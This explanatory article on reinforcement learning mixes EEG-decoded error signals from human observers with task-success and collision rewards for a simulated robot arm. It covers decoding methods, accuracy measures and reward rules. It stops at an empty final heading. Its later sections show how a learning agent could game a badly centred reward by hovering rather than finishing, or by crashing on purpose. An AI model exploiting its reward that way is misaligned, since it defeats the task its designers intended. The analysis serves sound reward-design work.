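# Combining implicit human feedback with task success and collision penalties in reinforcement learning

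## Rewards, sparse tasks and feedback read from a person

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. After the machine acts, it receives a number called the reward, which depends on what happened, and it gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more. A robot's reward usually comes from the task itself, with points added for success and subtracted for collisions. It can also come from the brain activity of a person watching the robot, which changes when the robot seems to make a mistake. Some recent systems add the two rewards together. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) describes a simulated task that shows why this combination can be useful.

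A robotic arm has to grasp a red can and put it down at a marked place on a cluttered table. A lemon, a cereal box, a green bottle and some bread are in the way. The simulator can detect when the gripper hits one of them. But Kim and colleagues point out that people typically prefer the arm to keep some distance from nearby objects, not just avoid hitting them, even if the path is longer and slower. The task's own reward doesn't include this preference, and a person at the table might find it hard to say how many centimetres are enough.

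### How an agent learns from reward

The task is divided into time steps for the learner, or agent. The *state* s is the situation at one step, here the position of the arm, the can and the obstacles. The *action* a is what the agent does next, such as a small movement of the joints. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r. Training changes the *policy* π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt at the task. Kim and colleagues gave each episode 1,000 steps and trained each policy for 150 episodes.

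The agent's aim is a high *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards scaled down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much rewards after the next one count, from almost nothing when γ is near 0 to almost their full value when it is near 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that comes 200 steps after the next one adds about 0.13 to the return.

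Two estimates of the return do most of the work. The *value function* V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onward if it keeps to its current policy. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and follows the policy after that. An agent with a good Q-function can choose well simply by picking the action with the highest Q-value. To learn one, it need not wait for the end of the episode, because the Q-values of neighbouring steps must agree with each other:

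Q(s, a) = expected value of r + γQ(s′, a′)

After each step, the agent compares its old estimate with the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step, and corrects the old estimate by part of the difference. Once the agent has made a successful delivery, many such corrections spread the value of that delivery backwards, from the moment the can touches down to the carrying, the lifting and the first reach.

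### Why a reward for success alone teaches so little

A *sparse reward* is zero at almost every step. If the arm is rewarded only when the can reaches its place, an untrained agent, which moves more or less at random, must grasp, lift, carry and release the can by luck before it learns anything. Until then, its Q-values all settle at zero, so it has no basis for preferring one action over another. If random movement succeeded once in 10,000 episodes, a training run of 150 episodes would have about a 1.5 per cent chance of containing at least one success.

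Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Their agents with sparse rewards had a success rate in test episodes of 0.00 in the first third of training, 0.01 in the second and 0.00 in the last. The "sparse" condition was not purely sparse, because it also subtracted reward for collisions between the gripper and the obstacles. This penalty discourages collisions but doesn't guide the agent toward the goal, and an arm can avoid every collision by hardly moving.

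Even if the agent succeeds by luck, the reward arrives long after most of the movements that led to it, and the agent has to work out which of several hundred actions contributed to the success. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021), a review of brain signals as feedback, lists this credit assignment problem among the reasons why reinforcement learning can need millions of samples for tasks that people find simple.

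The usual remedy is a *dense reward*, one that carries information at most steps. In the can task, Kim and colleagues added a reward for staying close to an optimal path. Late in training, the agents succeeded in 0.54 ± 0.45 of test episodes, so the dense reward worked, but unevenly. It also required someone to know the right path in advance, which is much of what the agent was supposed to learn. Dense rewards generally require expert knowledge and a lot of manual tuning, and a reward designed for one task rarely suits another.

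Rewards can also be wrong. Whoever writes a reward has to turn an intention into rules, and Poole and Lee describe how parts of the intention get lost. A cleaning robot may knock over furniture while cleaning the floor, or it may clean the room, dirty it again and collect the reward twice. The can task has a milder version of this problem. A reward for every centimetre of progress towards the goal favours the straight line, which may run right beside the bottle. The designer could add a penalty for closeness, but would then have to decide how close is too close and how heavily to penalise a near miss compared with a delay, and make these decisions again for a different table.

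### Learning from stored experience

When part of the reward comes from a person, the agent should make good use of it. *On-policy* algorithms learn from what the current policy has just done, so they need fresh experience for nearly every update. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn about one policy from another's actions, including those of the agent's earlier versions. An off-policy agent stores its past steps in a *replay buffer*, each as a record of state, action, reward and next state, and draws random batches from it for its updates. A single human reaction can therefore be used in many updates, even if it was misread.

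Kim and colleagues trained their arm with soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced and Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) refined in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. It trains two kinds of neural network together. The critic estimates the Q-function from the replay buffer, and the actor is the policy, which training moves towards actions with high Q-values. "Soft" refers to a bonus for randomness. The agent maximises the expected sum of r + τH(π(·|s)), where the entropy H measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over different actions, and the temperature τ sets the weight of the bonus. (Haarnoja and colleagues write the temperature as α, but the literature on human feedback also uses α for the weight of the human signal.) The bonus keeps the arm trying different routes early on, when it might otherwise settle for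 a poor one. It also makes the size of the rewards matter. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, but here it halves the relative weight of the bonus. Adding a human signal to the reward also changes the reward's size, and so can change that relative weight. Haarnoja and colleagues found that a badly chosen temperature can drastically degrade performance, and their refined version adjusts the temperature during training.

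### Explicit and implicit feedback

A person can supply the frequent guidance that a sparse task lacks. The obvious way is *explicit feedback*, which the person gives on purpose, for example by pressing a button for good or bad or choosing between two recorded attempts. The person means it as a judgement of the robot, so nobody has to guess whether it was one, but giving it is laborious. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, call continuous explicit feedback "very demanding and tiresome". *Evaluating robotic actions*, a study of surgical robots, raises a similar concern about physicians, for whom labelling a robot's movements would add to an already heavy workload. Comparing attempts spares the person from judging every step but can still require many judgements; Poole and Lee cite about 5,500 comparisons for agents learning Atari video games.

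*Implicit feedback* is an evaluation that researchers infer from reactions a person does not give deliberately. Poole and Lee reserve the word "implicit" for visible social cues and call brain signals "intrinsic", but most of the robot literature does not make this distinction. The most important reaction for the can task is the *error-related potential* (ErrP), a brief change in the brain's electrical activity when a person makes or notices an error. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records this activity through electrodes on the scalp, can detect an ErrP within about half a second of the event. A trained classifier, called the decoder, then estimates the probability that the person perceived an error. The speed of the signal helps to link the reaction to a particular movement of the arm. However, the signal is faint, and the person has to wear a cap of electrodes.

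Feedback can also be read from blood flow in the brain, though more slowly than from EEG. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) fitted 25 people with a headband that shines infrared light into the front of the head and measures changes in blood oxygen. The participants watched or steered agents in three simulated tasks, including one in which a robot arm had to place a cube. Classifiers separated good behaviour from poor with an average F1 score of 67 per cent (the score combines missed detections and false alarms, and 100 is perfect). The score fell to 46 per cent when there were three levels of behaviour to separate. Movement disrupts the measurement less than it disrupts EEG, but the signal lags by five to seven seconds, by which time the arm may have moved well past the bottle.

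Recording facial reactions takes only a camera, but interpreting them is hard because a smile can mean satisfaction or frustration, and a reaction may come late or even before the event. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) filmed 17 people as they watched a simulated taxi pick up passengers and crash into things. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to care, and they knew only that their reactions were being recorded. Six of the researchers then watched the films beside a disguised version of the game and tried to rank three kinds of event from best to worst. Five of them beat chance on average, but only one did so significantly after correction for multiple tests. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had 498 people rate an agent by pressing keys while a camera recorded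 their faces, so that the ratings could serve as labels for a model that predicts a person's feedback from the face. Facial expressions are not always implicit feedback, and Cui and colleagues note that some earlier studies explicitly asked people to teach with their faces.

Cui and colleagues expect implicit feedback to be less informative than explicit feedback over the same period, but defend it because it requires no extra effort from the person. That is true of someone who would be watching the robot anyway, but not of someone watching only to train it. Each policy in the can task trained for 150,000 steps, which would take nearly 42 hours at one judgement per second. Nobody would press a button or watch attentively for that long. Attention matters because boredom and heavy mental workload both weakened the ErrP in experiments reviewed by Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026) in *Error-related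 potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*.

Kim and colleagues avoided this difficulty by replaying old EEG recordings from 12 people who had watched a different, real robot. The decoder received stretches of these recordings while the simulated arm moved, so no one in the experiment ever saw the can pass the bottle. The results can show how an agent responds to a noisy error signal, but they are weak evidence that it learned a real person's preference for clearance.

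### From brain signal to robot reward

Learning from ErrPs predates these experiments. *To Err Is Human* (Chavarriaga, Ferrez and Millán, 2007) studied the potentials in people who monitored a system they could not control. In *Learning from EEG Error-related Potentials in Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Chavarriaga and Millán, 2010), the user acted as a critic, and any decision by the agent that drew an ErrP became less likely. *Robot Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based reward signals* (Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez, 2010) used the decoded signal as the reward. Two people watched a simulated robot reach for one of five positions, and the robot earned +1 when the decoder found no error, −0.5 for a small error and −1 for a large one. A review, *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022), reports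 that 92 per cent of the learning runs found the right target for one viewer and about 75 per cent for the other. ErrPs also appeared when four people watched a real robot arm. *Single Trial Recognition of Error-Related Potentials During Observation of Robot Operation* (Iturrate, Montesano and Minguez) classified their single reactions with about 80 per cent accuracy, though the classifier could barely distinguish small errors from large ones.

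In most of these early systems, the brain signal replaced the task's reward. That suits a robot that only has to infer which of five positions a person has in mind. It suits the can task less well, because the simulator can detect with certainty whether the can arrived, whereas the decoder can be wrong. Kim and colleagues therefore kept both signals. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also kept both, for an arm with seven joints reaching among obstacles.

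At each step, the agent receives the environment reward (r_env), which covers success and collisions, plus a human term (r_h), which the system computes from the person's decoded reaction and multiplies by a feedback weight (α). The agent trains only on the sum, called the composite reward (r_total). The human term guides the agent during the long stretch before the arm first delivers the can, and the environment reward keeps the learning tied to whether the can arrives. Experiments have to determine whether the arm learns faster or better this way. The arm that earns the most reward also may not be the one the person at the table would have chosen.

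## How a brain recording becomes an estimate of error

The human term starts from the error probability (p), the decoder's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely it is that the observer perceived an error. Kim and colleagues computed p from two seconds of EEG, using steps that most ErrP studies follow in some form.

### From electrodes to a probability

The recording begins as voltages from 32 electrodes, sampled 1,000 times a second. Blinks, muscle tension, mains power and the brain's other activity can all swamp the ErrP. A filter keeps only the part of the signal between 1 and 20 cycles per second (Hz), which removes slow drifts and most of the noise from muscles and mains power. Software then resamples the signal to 256 values a second, which is plenty because little of the signal remains above 20 Hz. It also re-references the signal, expressing each electrode's voltage relative to a common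 level, such as the average of all the electrodes. It then cuts out a two-second window timed to the robot's action. With 32 channels and 512 time points, each window holds 16,384 numbers.

A single reaction is hard to see even in a clean window. Kim and colleagues used recordings from Ehrlich and Cheng (2018), *A Feasibility Study for Validating Robot Actions Using EEG-Based Error-Related Potentials*. Averaged over many trials, the response to a robot's mistake differed from the response to a correct movement by a negative dip, then a positive peak, then another positive peak after about half a second. But at the electrode on the crown of the head, whether the movement was a mistake accounted for only 4 per cent of the variation in voltage, even at the most informative moment. A decoder therefore has to combine weak evidence from many electrodes and moments.

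EEGNet, a small convolutional neural network designed for EEG, combines it in stages. Its temporal filters slide along each channel and respond to particular rhythms. Its spatial filters then weight the electrodes, so that the network can emphasise the areas where the ErrP is strong and cancel activity that appears everywhere. Later layers condense the result into two scores, z₀ for "no error" and z₁ for "error", and a function called softmax turns the scores into a probability:

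p = e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁)

Equal scores give p = 0.5. If the error score is higher by 1, p is about 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, p is about 0.95.

Training adjusts the filters using labelled windows. If p is the predicted probability of error, the loss for each window is −log p when the label is "error" and −log(1 − p) when it is not. For a real error, the loss is 0.11 at p = 0.9 and 2.3 at p = 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. A small network suits the small amount of data one person can provide. Akinola, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Robot Learning via Human Brain Signals*, collected only about 600 labelled robot actions to train a decoder, and they cut down EEGNet's filters to stop it from memorising the data.

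### The recordings behind the can experiment

Ehrlich and Cheng recorded 13 people and analysed 11, excluding one for corrupted data and one for medication. Kim and colleagues describe the dataset as having 12. Each participant faced a screen with a NAO, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall, crouching in front of it. A white square appeared to the left, to the right or above, and the participant pressed the matching arrow key. The robot then turned its head towards the square or, in a scripted error, in a wrong direction. It erred in 20 per cent of trials in half of the blocks and in 50 per cent in the other half. Each person completed 500 trials with the robot and another 500 with an on-screen cursor in its place.

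This differs from watching an arm carry a can because the head turn was a response to the participant's own key press, so the person was interacting with the robot as well as observing it. Akinola and colleagues treat the reaction to another agent's mistake as a separate type of ErrP, and cite earlier work that found it harder to decode than the other types. The head turn also took only 130 milliseconds, so the window has a clear starting point, whereas an arm that drifts too close to a bottle has no clear moment of error.

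The two-second window may also capture a reaction to a visual cue that doesn't appear when the gripper passes a bottle in the can task. In Ehrlich and Cheng's trials, a green or red frame appeared around the square 200 milliseconds after the head stopped, to show whether the movement had been right. Their own decoder used the signal only up to 600 milliseconds after the head began to turn, which left little time for a reaction to the frame. The two-second window includes that reaction, so a decoder trained on it could partly be recognising the response to a red frame.

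Kim and colleagues used *leave-one-subject-out* validation, training each decoder on recordings from eleven people and testing it on the twelfth. This estimates how well a decoder would work for a new user without calibration data, but not how well it would work on a new task. Ehrlich and Cheng tested transfer between tasks by training decoders on the cursor trials and applying them to the same person's robot trials. These decoders detected 34.9 per cent of the wrong head turns, compared with 66.1 per cent for decoders trained on the robot trials. They advise against such reuse without recalibration. Going from a turning head to a moving arm is probably a bigger change than going from a cursor to a head.

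Another problem with replaying old recordings is how to match them to the simulated arm's movements. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, which used the same dataset, describes a new probability at each of 250,000 training steps. Each person supplied fewer than 500 usable robot trials, so each window must have come up about 500 times. The researchers do not explain how they matched windows to movements in either experiment. Unless they paired error windows with bad movements, p would have been unrelated to what the arm was doing.

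### Riemannian decoding

EEGNet learns its filters through training, whereas Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, used a method that calculates most of its filters directly. They recorded EEG from people watching an agent play three simple grid games: Wobble, in which a cursor moves left or right to a target; Catch, in which a cart catches a falling egg; and Maze. They kept frequencies from 0.5 to 40 Hz and extracted 800-millisecond windows.

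A procedure called xDAWN then finds the weighted combinations of electrodes in which the typical response stands out most from the noise. The method joins each window to the average responses for correct and wrong actions and computes a *covariance matrix*, a table of how strongly each pair of signals rises and falls together. The covariance of a window alone ignores the order of events, but the entries that pair the window with an average response reflect it, because they measure how closely the window follows the typical time course of a reaction to an error.

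Covariance matrices are better compared on a logarithmic scale than by ordinary subtraction. With a single signal, the matrix is one positive number, the variance. Variances of 1, 10 and 100 grow by the same factor each time. Their logarithms are equally spaced, but subtracting the variances themselves makes the second gap ten times as large as the first. Riemannian geometry, the mathematics of curved spaces, extends this idea to whole matrices. The method takes the logarithm of each matrix relative to an average one and writes the result as a list of numbers. A linear regression turns the list into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or no. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on the training data.

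This method has fewer parameters to fit than a neural network, which helps when each person has spent less than 15 minutes on a game. Xu and colleagues also chose it because it is less sensitive to exact electrode placement. But their yes-or-no output discards the difference between a doubtful reaction and a clear one. Kim and colleagues keep that difference by using p itself. None of these researchers ran both methods on the same recordings, so it is unclear which decodes better.

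### Where the labels come from

A decoder learns whatever separates the windows labelled "error" from the rest. The label usually does not come from the person wearing the cap.

Ehrlich and Cheng took their labels from the script, which is reasonable for head turns because almost anyone would agree that looking away from the square is wrong. In *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, Kim and colleagues likewise preprogrammed a robot to move in the wrong direction in 11 per cent of trials. Errors are harder to define when a robot has to find its way around obstacles. Akinola and colleagues showed people a simulated wheeled robot crossing a room. Every 1.5 seconds it moved forward 30 centimetres or turned 30 degrees to one side. A path planner based on Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route, computed the best action at each step, and the researchers labelled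 any other action an error.

Their decoder therefore learned to detect departures from the planner's optimum, which are not necessarily the moves the observer dislikes. Suppose the robot leaves the shortest route to give a table more room. The observer may approve and produce no ErrP, but the window is still labelled as containing one in the training data. If the robot instead takes the shortest route and nearly scrapes the table, the observer may react strongly to an action labelled correct. A few such cases only add noise, but if they cluster around obstacles, the decoder will be least reliable where clearance matters most. This problem won't show up in the test score, because the planner labels the test data too. Akinola and colleagues' participants spent five minutes learning the task beforehand, which may have brought their judgements of the robot's moves closer to the planner's labels.

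*Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, 2025) used a more lenient standard to label its blood-oxygen recordings. Because a task can have several good solutions, the study compared each action with the choices of ten near-optimal policies and averaged the differences. A good but unusual route could still score badly, because the study used the average difference and not the difference from the closest match. A later paper by the same group, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges that such labels may not reflect the participant's true judgement.

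The alternative is to ask the observer. In *Inferring individual evaluation criteria for reaching trajectories with obstacle avoidance* (Iwane, Billard and Millán, 2023), 17 people watched a real robot arm move around a wine glass and released a joystick when they thought the arm was getting too close, so the labels reflected each person's own standard. A model based on the length of the path and its closest distance to the glass predicted a person's responses with 92.2 per cent accuracy when built from that person's releases, and 89.7 per cent when built from other people's. People therefore agreed on most judgements and differed mainly on borderline paths. *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators* also reports ErrPs when a robot's path seemed likely to pass an obstacle more closely than the user preferred.

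These two studies come closest to showing that an ErrP can reflect the preference involved in the can task. Iwane and colleagues' decoder separated error trials from correct ones well, but participants released a joystick only in the error trials, so some of the decoder's success may have come from brain activity related to moving the hand.

Observers can also grade a robot's behaviour. In *Hybrid Brain-Computer-Interfacing for Human-Compliant Robots*, users rated a robot continuously from −1 to 1 with a thumbstick. But labels given by hand also contain mistakes. Xu and colleagues asked online workers to press one key for a correct move in a maze and another for a wrong one. With 1.5 seconds between moves, the workers correctly labelled only 53 per cent of the wrong moves, even after the researchers excluded workers who responded to fewer than half of all moves. At two moves a second, the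 figure fell to 22 per cent. Even attentive people would struggle to label every step at that speed, though paid online workers may be less attentive than volunteers in a laboratory.

### How accurate the decoders are

The published scores look similar at first, but they measure different things.

| Study | What people watched or did | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich and Cheng | Robot head turns (EEG) | Accuracy | 69.0% on average |
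| Kim and colleagues | Recordings from the same dataset | Accuracy | 70–90% for most people |
| Akinola and colleagues | Simulated wheeled robot (EEG) | Accuracy | 55–75%, depending on the person |
| Xu and colleagues | Three grid games (EEG) | AUC | 0.77 Wobble, 0.83 Catch, 0.89 Maze |
| Iwane and colleagues | Real arm passing a wine glass (EEG) | AUC | 0.86 |
| Santaniello and colleagues, 2026 | Simulated arm, watched or steered (blood oxygen) | F1 | 0.67–0.72 for two classes, 0.47–0.50 for three |

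*Accuracy* is the share of all windows that the decoder classifies correctly, so it depends on how common errors are. About two thirds of the usable robot trials in Ehrlich and Cheng's data were correct, so a decoder that always output "no error" would be about 67 per cent accurate on them. Accuracy is easier to judge alongside *sensitivity*, the share of real errors that the decoder detects, and *specificity*, the share of correct actions that it classifies as correct. Ehrlich and Cheng report a sensitivity of 66.1 per cent and a specificity of 70.6 per cent, so their decoders were not just choosing the more common class. Kim and colleagues report neither measure. Most of Kim and colleagues' decoders also did better on people they had not been trained on than Ehrlich and Cheng's did, on average, on people they had been trained on. One would expect the opposite. The different network, the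 longer window and the mix of trials could all have contributed.

Akinola and colleagues set aside 8 per cent of their data, about 48 actions, for testing. With a test set this small, a score of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. In their main experiment, the decoders for five people scored 60 to 67 per cent. The other two scored 56 and 57 per cent and were too weak to guide the robot's learning.

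*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen error window gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Chance is 0.5, and AUC does not depend on the threshold or the frequency of errors. If the scores of the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, Xu and colleagues' AUCs of 0.77, 0.83 and 0.89 correspond to accuracies of about 70, 75 and 81 per cent on an even mix of error and correct windows. Their measured accuracies for 12 people who watched the Maze game were lower, averaging 73 per cent for wrong moves and 70 per cent for correct ones. AUC also fell when they moved a decoder between games without retraining, to 0.81 on Maze for a decoder trained on Catch and 0.69 for one trained on Wobble.

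Santaniello and colleagues do not specify whether their blood-oxygen F1 score of 0.67 to 0.72 covers one class or averages both. If half the examples belong to a class, a decoder that always predicts that class gets an F1 of 0.67 for it, but only 0.33 averaged over both classes. The result could therefore be weak or respectable. Their windows also lasted only four seconds, less than the usual delay of the blood-oxygen response, so a window that ends with an action may mostly reflect what happened before the action.

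### What a wrong estimate does to the reward

Suppose the decoder gives a yes-or-no signal and the agent loses one point for each alarm. A bad action triggers an alarm with a probability equal to the sensitivity. A good action triggers one with probability (1 − specificity). On average, then:

expected human term after a bad action = −sensitivity

expected human term after a good action = −(1 − specificity)

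gap between them = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect decoder would give a gap of 1, and decoder error multiplies that gap by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). The same factor applies whatever two rewards the designer assigns to "alarm" and "no alarm". The factor is 0.4 when sensitivity and specificity are both 70 per cent, 0.2 when both are 60 per cent, and 0 when both are 50 per cent.

Ehrlich and Cheng's transfer test shows why this factor is more informative than accuracy. Decoders trained on robot trials and decoders trained on cursor trials were almost equally accurate, at 69.0 and 68.3 per cent. But the cursor-trained decoders had a sensitivity of 34.9 per cent and a specificity of 86.4 per cent, which gives a factor of 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the robot-trained decoders. An agent would receive little more than half as much guidance from the cursor-trained decoders.

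If the decoder's mistakes are random, a good action still earns more reward than a bad one on average, but the agent needs more reactions to tell them apart. For the gap between the two actions' average rewards to reach twice its standard error, the agent needs about 11 reactions to each action at 70 per cent decoder accuracy, 48 at 60 per cent and 198 at 55 per cent. These must be separate reactions, because reusing a misread one from the replay buffer doesn't correct it.

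Decoder mistakes that depend on the situation are more harmful. Suppose lifting the can high over the bottle is the better choice, but surprises the observer and triggers an alarm 45 per cent of the time. Sliding past too closely draws only a weak reaction and triggers an alarm 35 per cent of the time. The human term then favours sliding past, and further training only reinforces that preference. The agent may also learn to avoid part of the table if the decoder gives more false alarms there.

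Xu and colleagues found signs of such dependence. Averaged over people, accuracy varied about twice as much among wrong moves as among correct ones. The decoders recognised 77 per cent of errors in which the agent moved to a wrong cell, but 72 per cent of those in which it wrongly stayed put. This difference slightly favours an agent that does nothing. Reactions that fade as a mistake becomes familiar would cause a similar distortion.

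Researchers have mostly tested robustness against random mistakes. Akinola and colleagues simulated feedback that was correct 55, 60 or 70 per cent of the time. In a 2026 experiment, Santaniello and colleagues flipped the classifier's output with probability τ, which multiplies the factor by (1 − 2τ). An agent that copes with such noise may still go wrong if the decoder consistently misreads one kind of movement.

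### When errors become rare

As a robot improves, a smaller share of the decoder's alarms are real, because the robot makes fewer errors while its correct actions keep triggering false alarms. If a decoder has 70 per cent sensitivity and specificity, and 20 per cent of 1,000 actions are errors, it detects 140 of the 200 errors and raises false alarms for 240 of the 800 correct actions, so 37 per cent of its 380 alarms are real. If only 5 per cent of the actions are errors, it detects 35 of the 50 errors and raises 285 false alarms, so 11 per cent of its alarms are real.

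The average gap between good and bad actions is 0.4 in both cases, so a reward that adds up many reactions still favours good actions. But a system that responds to single alarms, for example by stopping the arm, would be wrong nearly nine times out of ten in the second case. If the decoder's scores follow the bell curves described above, raising the threshold until only 5 per cent of correct actions trigger false alarms would make about 22 per cent of alarms real, but the decoder would then miss almost three quarters of the errors.

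Using p instead of a yes or no doesn't remove the problem, because p depends on how common errors were in training. About a third of Ehrlich and Cheng's robot trials were errors. If a well-calibrated decoder trained on that mix gives a window p = 0.5, such a window is about twice as likely to occur after an error as after a correct action. Once only 5 per cent of the robot's actions are errors, the same window means the probability of an error is about 9 per cent. Kim and colleagues kept the decoder fixed while the arm learned, and describe no correction for the change in error rate.

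## Adding the human term to the task reward

The decoder's error probability becomes part of the agent's reward through two choices. One is a rule that turns p into the human term, and the other is the weight on that term:

r_total = r_env + α·r_h

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (November 2025) gives this sum as an equation. For their July 2025 can experiment, Kim and colleagues describe the combination only in words.

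Before either robot-arm experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) added a model of a trainer's key presses to the task reward in the same way, but reduced its weight after every episode. In Knox and Stone's view, only the task reward defined good behaviour, and human guidance should fade. The two robot-arm experiments kept the weight α fixed, so the human term remained part of the agent's goal until training ended. Kim and colleagues suggest the opposite of Knox and Stone's schedule, with a weight that starts low and rises as the agent learns.

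### Three ways to turn p into a reward

Kim and colleagues used r_h = 1 − p in July, and the November experiment used r_h = 0.5 − p. Many earlier systems treated an ErrP as a yes-or-no event, which is equivalent to a fixed penalty whenever p passes a threshold. In the table, the threshold is 0.5 and the penalty is 1.

| Rule for r_h | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − p | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
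| 0.5 − p | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| −1 if p > 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The first two rules always differ by exactly 0.5, so the difference in score between any two actions is the same under both. For example, a movement with p = 0.2 scores 0.5α higher than one with p = 0.7. The fixed penalty separates those two movements by α, but it treats p = 0.1 and p = 0.45 the same.

The November paper subtracts p from 0.5 so that uncertain predictions contribute little. A decoder that has learned nothing and always outputs 0.5 then adds nothing to the reward, whereas under 1 − p it would add 0.5α at every step. The human term can still be positive on average. About a third of the robot trials in the EEG recordings used in both experiments were errors, so a well-calibrated decoder would give an average p of about 0.33 on that mix, and an average human term of about +0.17. With α = 0.3, the agent would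 receive about 0.05 a step, even if the recordings had no connection with what the arm was doing.

### Why the zero point matters

Whether such a constant does any harm depends on how episodes end. Suppose every episode lasts exactly T steps, and every step's reward goes up by c. The return of every policy then rises by the same amount:

c + γc + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, adding a constant 0.05 to the reward per step adds 5 to every return. The differences between policies stay the same, so 1 − p and 0.5 − p have the same best policy.

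This changes if success ends the episode, because the agent then receives no further reward. A policy that succeeds after 100 steps receives the constant 100 times, while one that never succeeds receives it until time runs out, so the constant rewards the agent for not finishing.

Take γ = 0.99, a success reward of 1 and a decoder that outputs p = 0.2 while the arm behaves well. Under 1 − p with α = 0.1, each step of good behaviour earns 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. An arm holding the can just above its place has two options:

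put the can down now: 1 + 0.08 = 1.08

hold it there for ever: 0.08/(1 − 0.99) = 8

Limiting episodes to 1,000 steps barely changes the second figure, because discounting makes later rewards negligible. The arm therefore gets the highest return by lingering instead of finishing the task.

Centring the rule doesn't remove the incentive. Under 0.5 − p with α = 0.3, each good step earns 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and loitering is worth 9. In general, if each step of waiting earns c and success earns R, waiting one more step pays whenever

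c > R(1 − γ)/γ

For R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.01 per step. At p = 0.2, α would have to be below 0.013 with a human term of 1 − p, or below 0.034 with 0.5 − p, but the smallest weight in either experiment was 0.1. Instead of lowering α, one could raise the success reward to about 8 or 9.

Centring does help if the person objects to the delay. Someone watching an arm hover over the table may start to see that as a mistake, and p would rise. Under 0.5 − p with α = 0.3, hovering stops earning a net reward once p passes about 0.47. Under 1 − p with α = 0.1, it earns a net reward until p reaches about 0.9. But an ErrP is a brief reaction to an event, and a hovering arm produces few events. Xu and colleagues' decoders did detect most of the times a game agent wrongly stayed put, but those games moved in distinct turns, so the viewer knew when a move was due.

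A lower discount factor also weakens the incentive to loiter. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), which trains an underwater robot to follow pipelines, lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.95 to shorten the agent's planning horizon relative to a bonus for completing the route. In the example above, γ = 0.95 would cut the value of loitering from 8 to 1.6, still more than the 1.08 for finishing. At γ = 0.9, loitering would be worth 0.8 and the arm would put the can down. But a success 200 steps away, worth 0.13 at γ = 0.99, is worth about 0.00004 at γ = 0.95 and practically nothing at γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the arm would therefore stop loitering near the goal, but from the far side of the table it would have almost no reason to go there.

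When an episode stops only because time has run out, the agent should normally still count the estimated value of the state it stopped in, as Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022) explain in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* If the software treats the cut-off as a real ending, it sets that value to zero, which makes the Q-values wrong. The error grows with the size of the constant in the reward. *Bridging the Gap* (2026), a paper on training legged robots, lists this mistake among three reasons why standard soft actor-critic fails when many simulations run in parallel.

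### When ending the episode is a relief

If the human term is usually negative, the incentive reverses. Suppose p stays near 0.7 whatever the arm does, either because most of its early movements really are mistakes or because the decoder reads this person badly. Under 0.5 − p with α = 0.3, each step now costs 0.06, and an episode that never ends costs 6. If a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, hitting the bottle at once gives −1.06. That is better than going on for ever, and also better than succeeding too slowly. A success n steps away is worth

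−0.06(1 − 0.99ⁿ)/0.01 + 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

which is −1.02 for n = 34 and −1.07 for n = 35. If the arm needs 35 steps or more to deliver the can, it does better by crashing immediately.

With 1 − p as the human term, the same decoder output would still give a positive reward, 0.09 per step at α = 0.3, which would remove the arm's incentive to crash but give it an incentive to loiter.

A fixed penalty never rewards loitering, because a step can earn at most zero. However, with a specificity of 70 per cent and α = 0.3, false alarms subtract an average of 0.09 per step even when the arm's behaviour is faultless. An immediate crash then yields a higher expected return than any success 24 or more steps away. A larger collision penalty would prevent this, as would letting the episode continue after a collision. Either way, the designer has to know how much the human term subtracts over a whole episode before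 choosing the penalty.

### What happened when people supplied the reward

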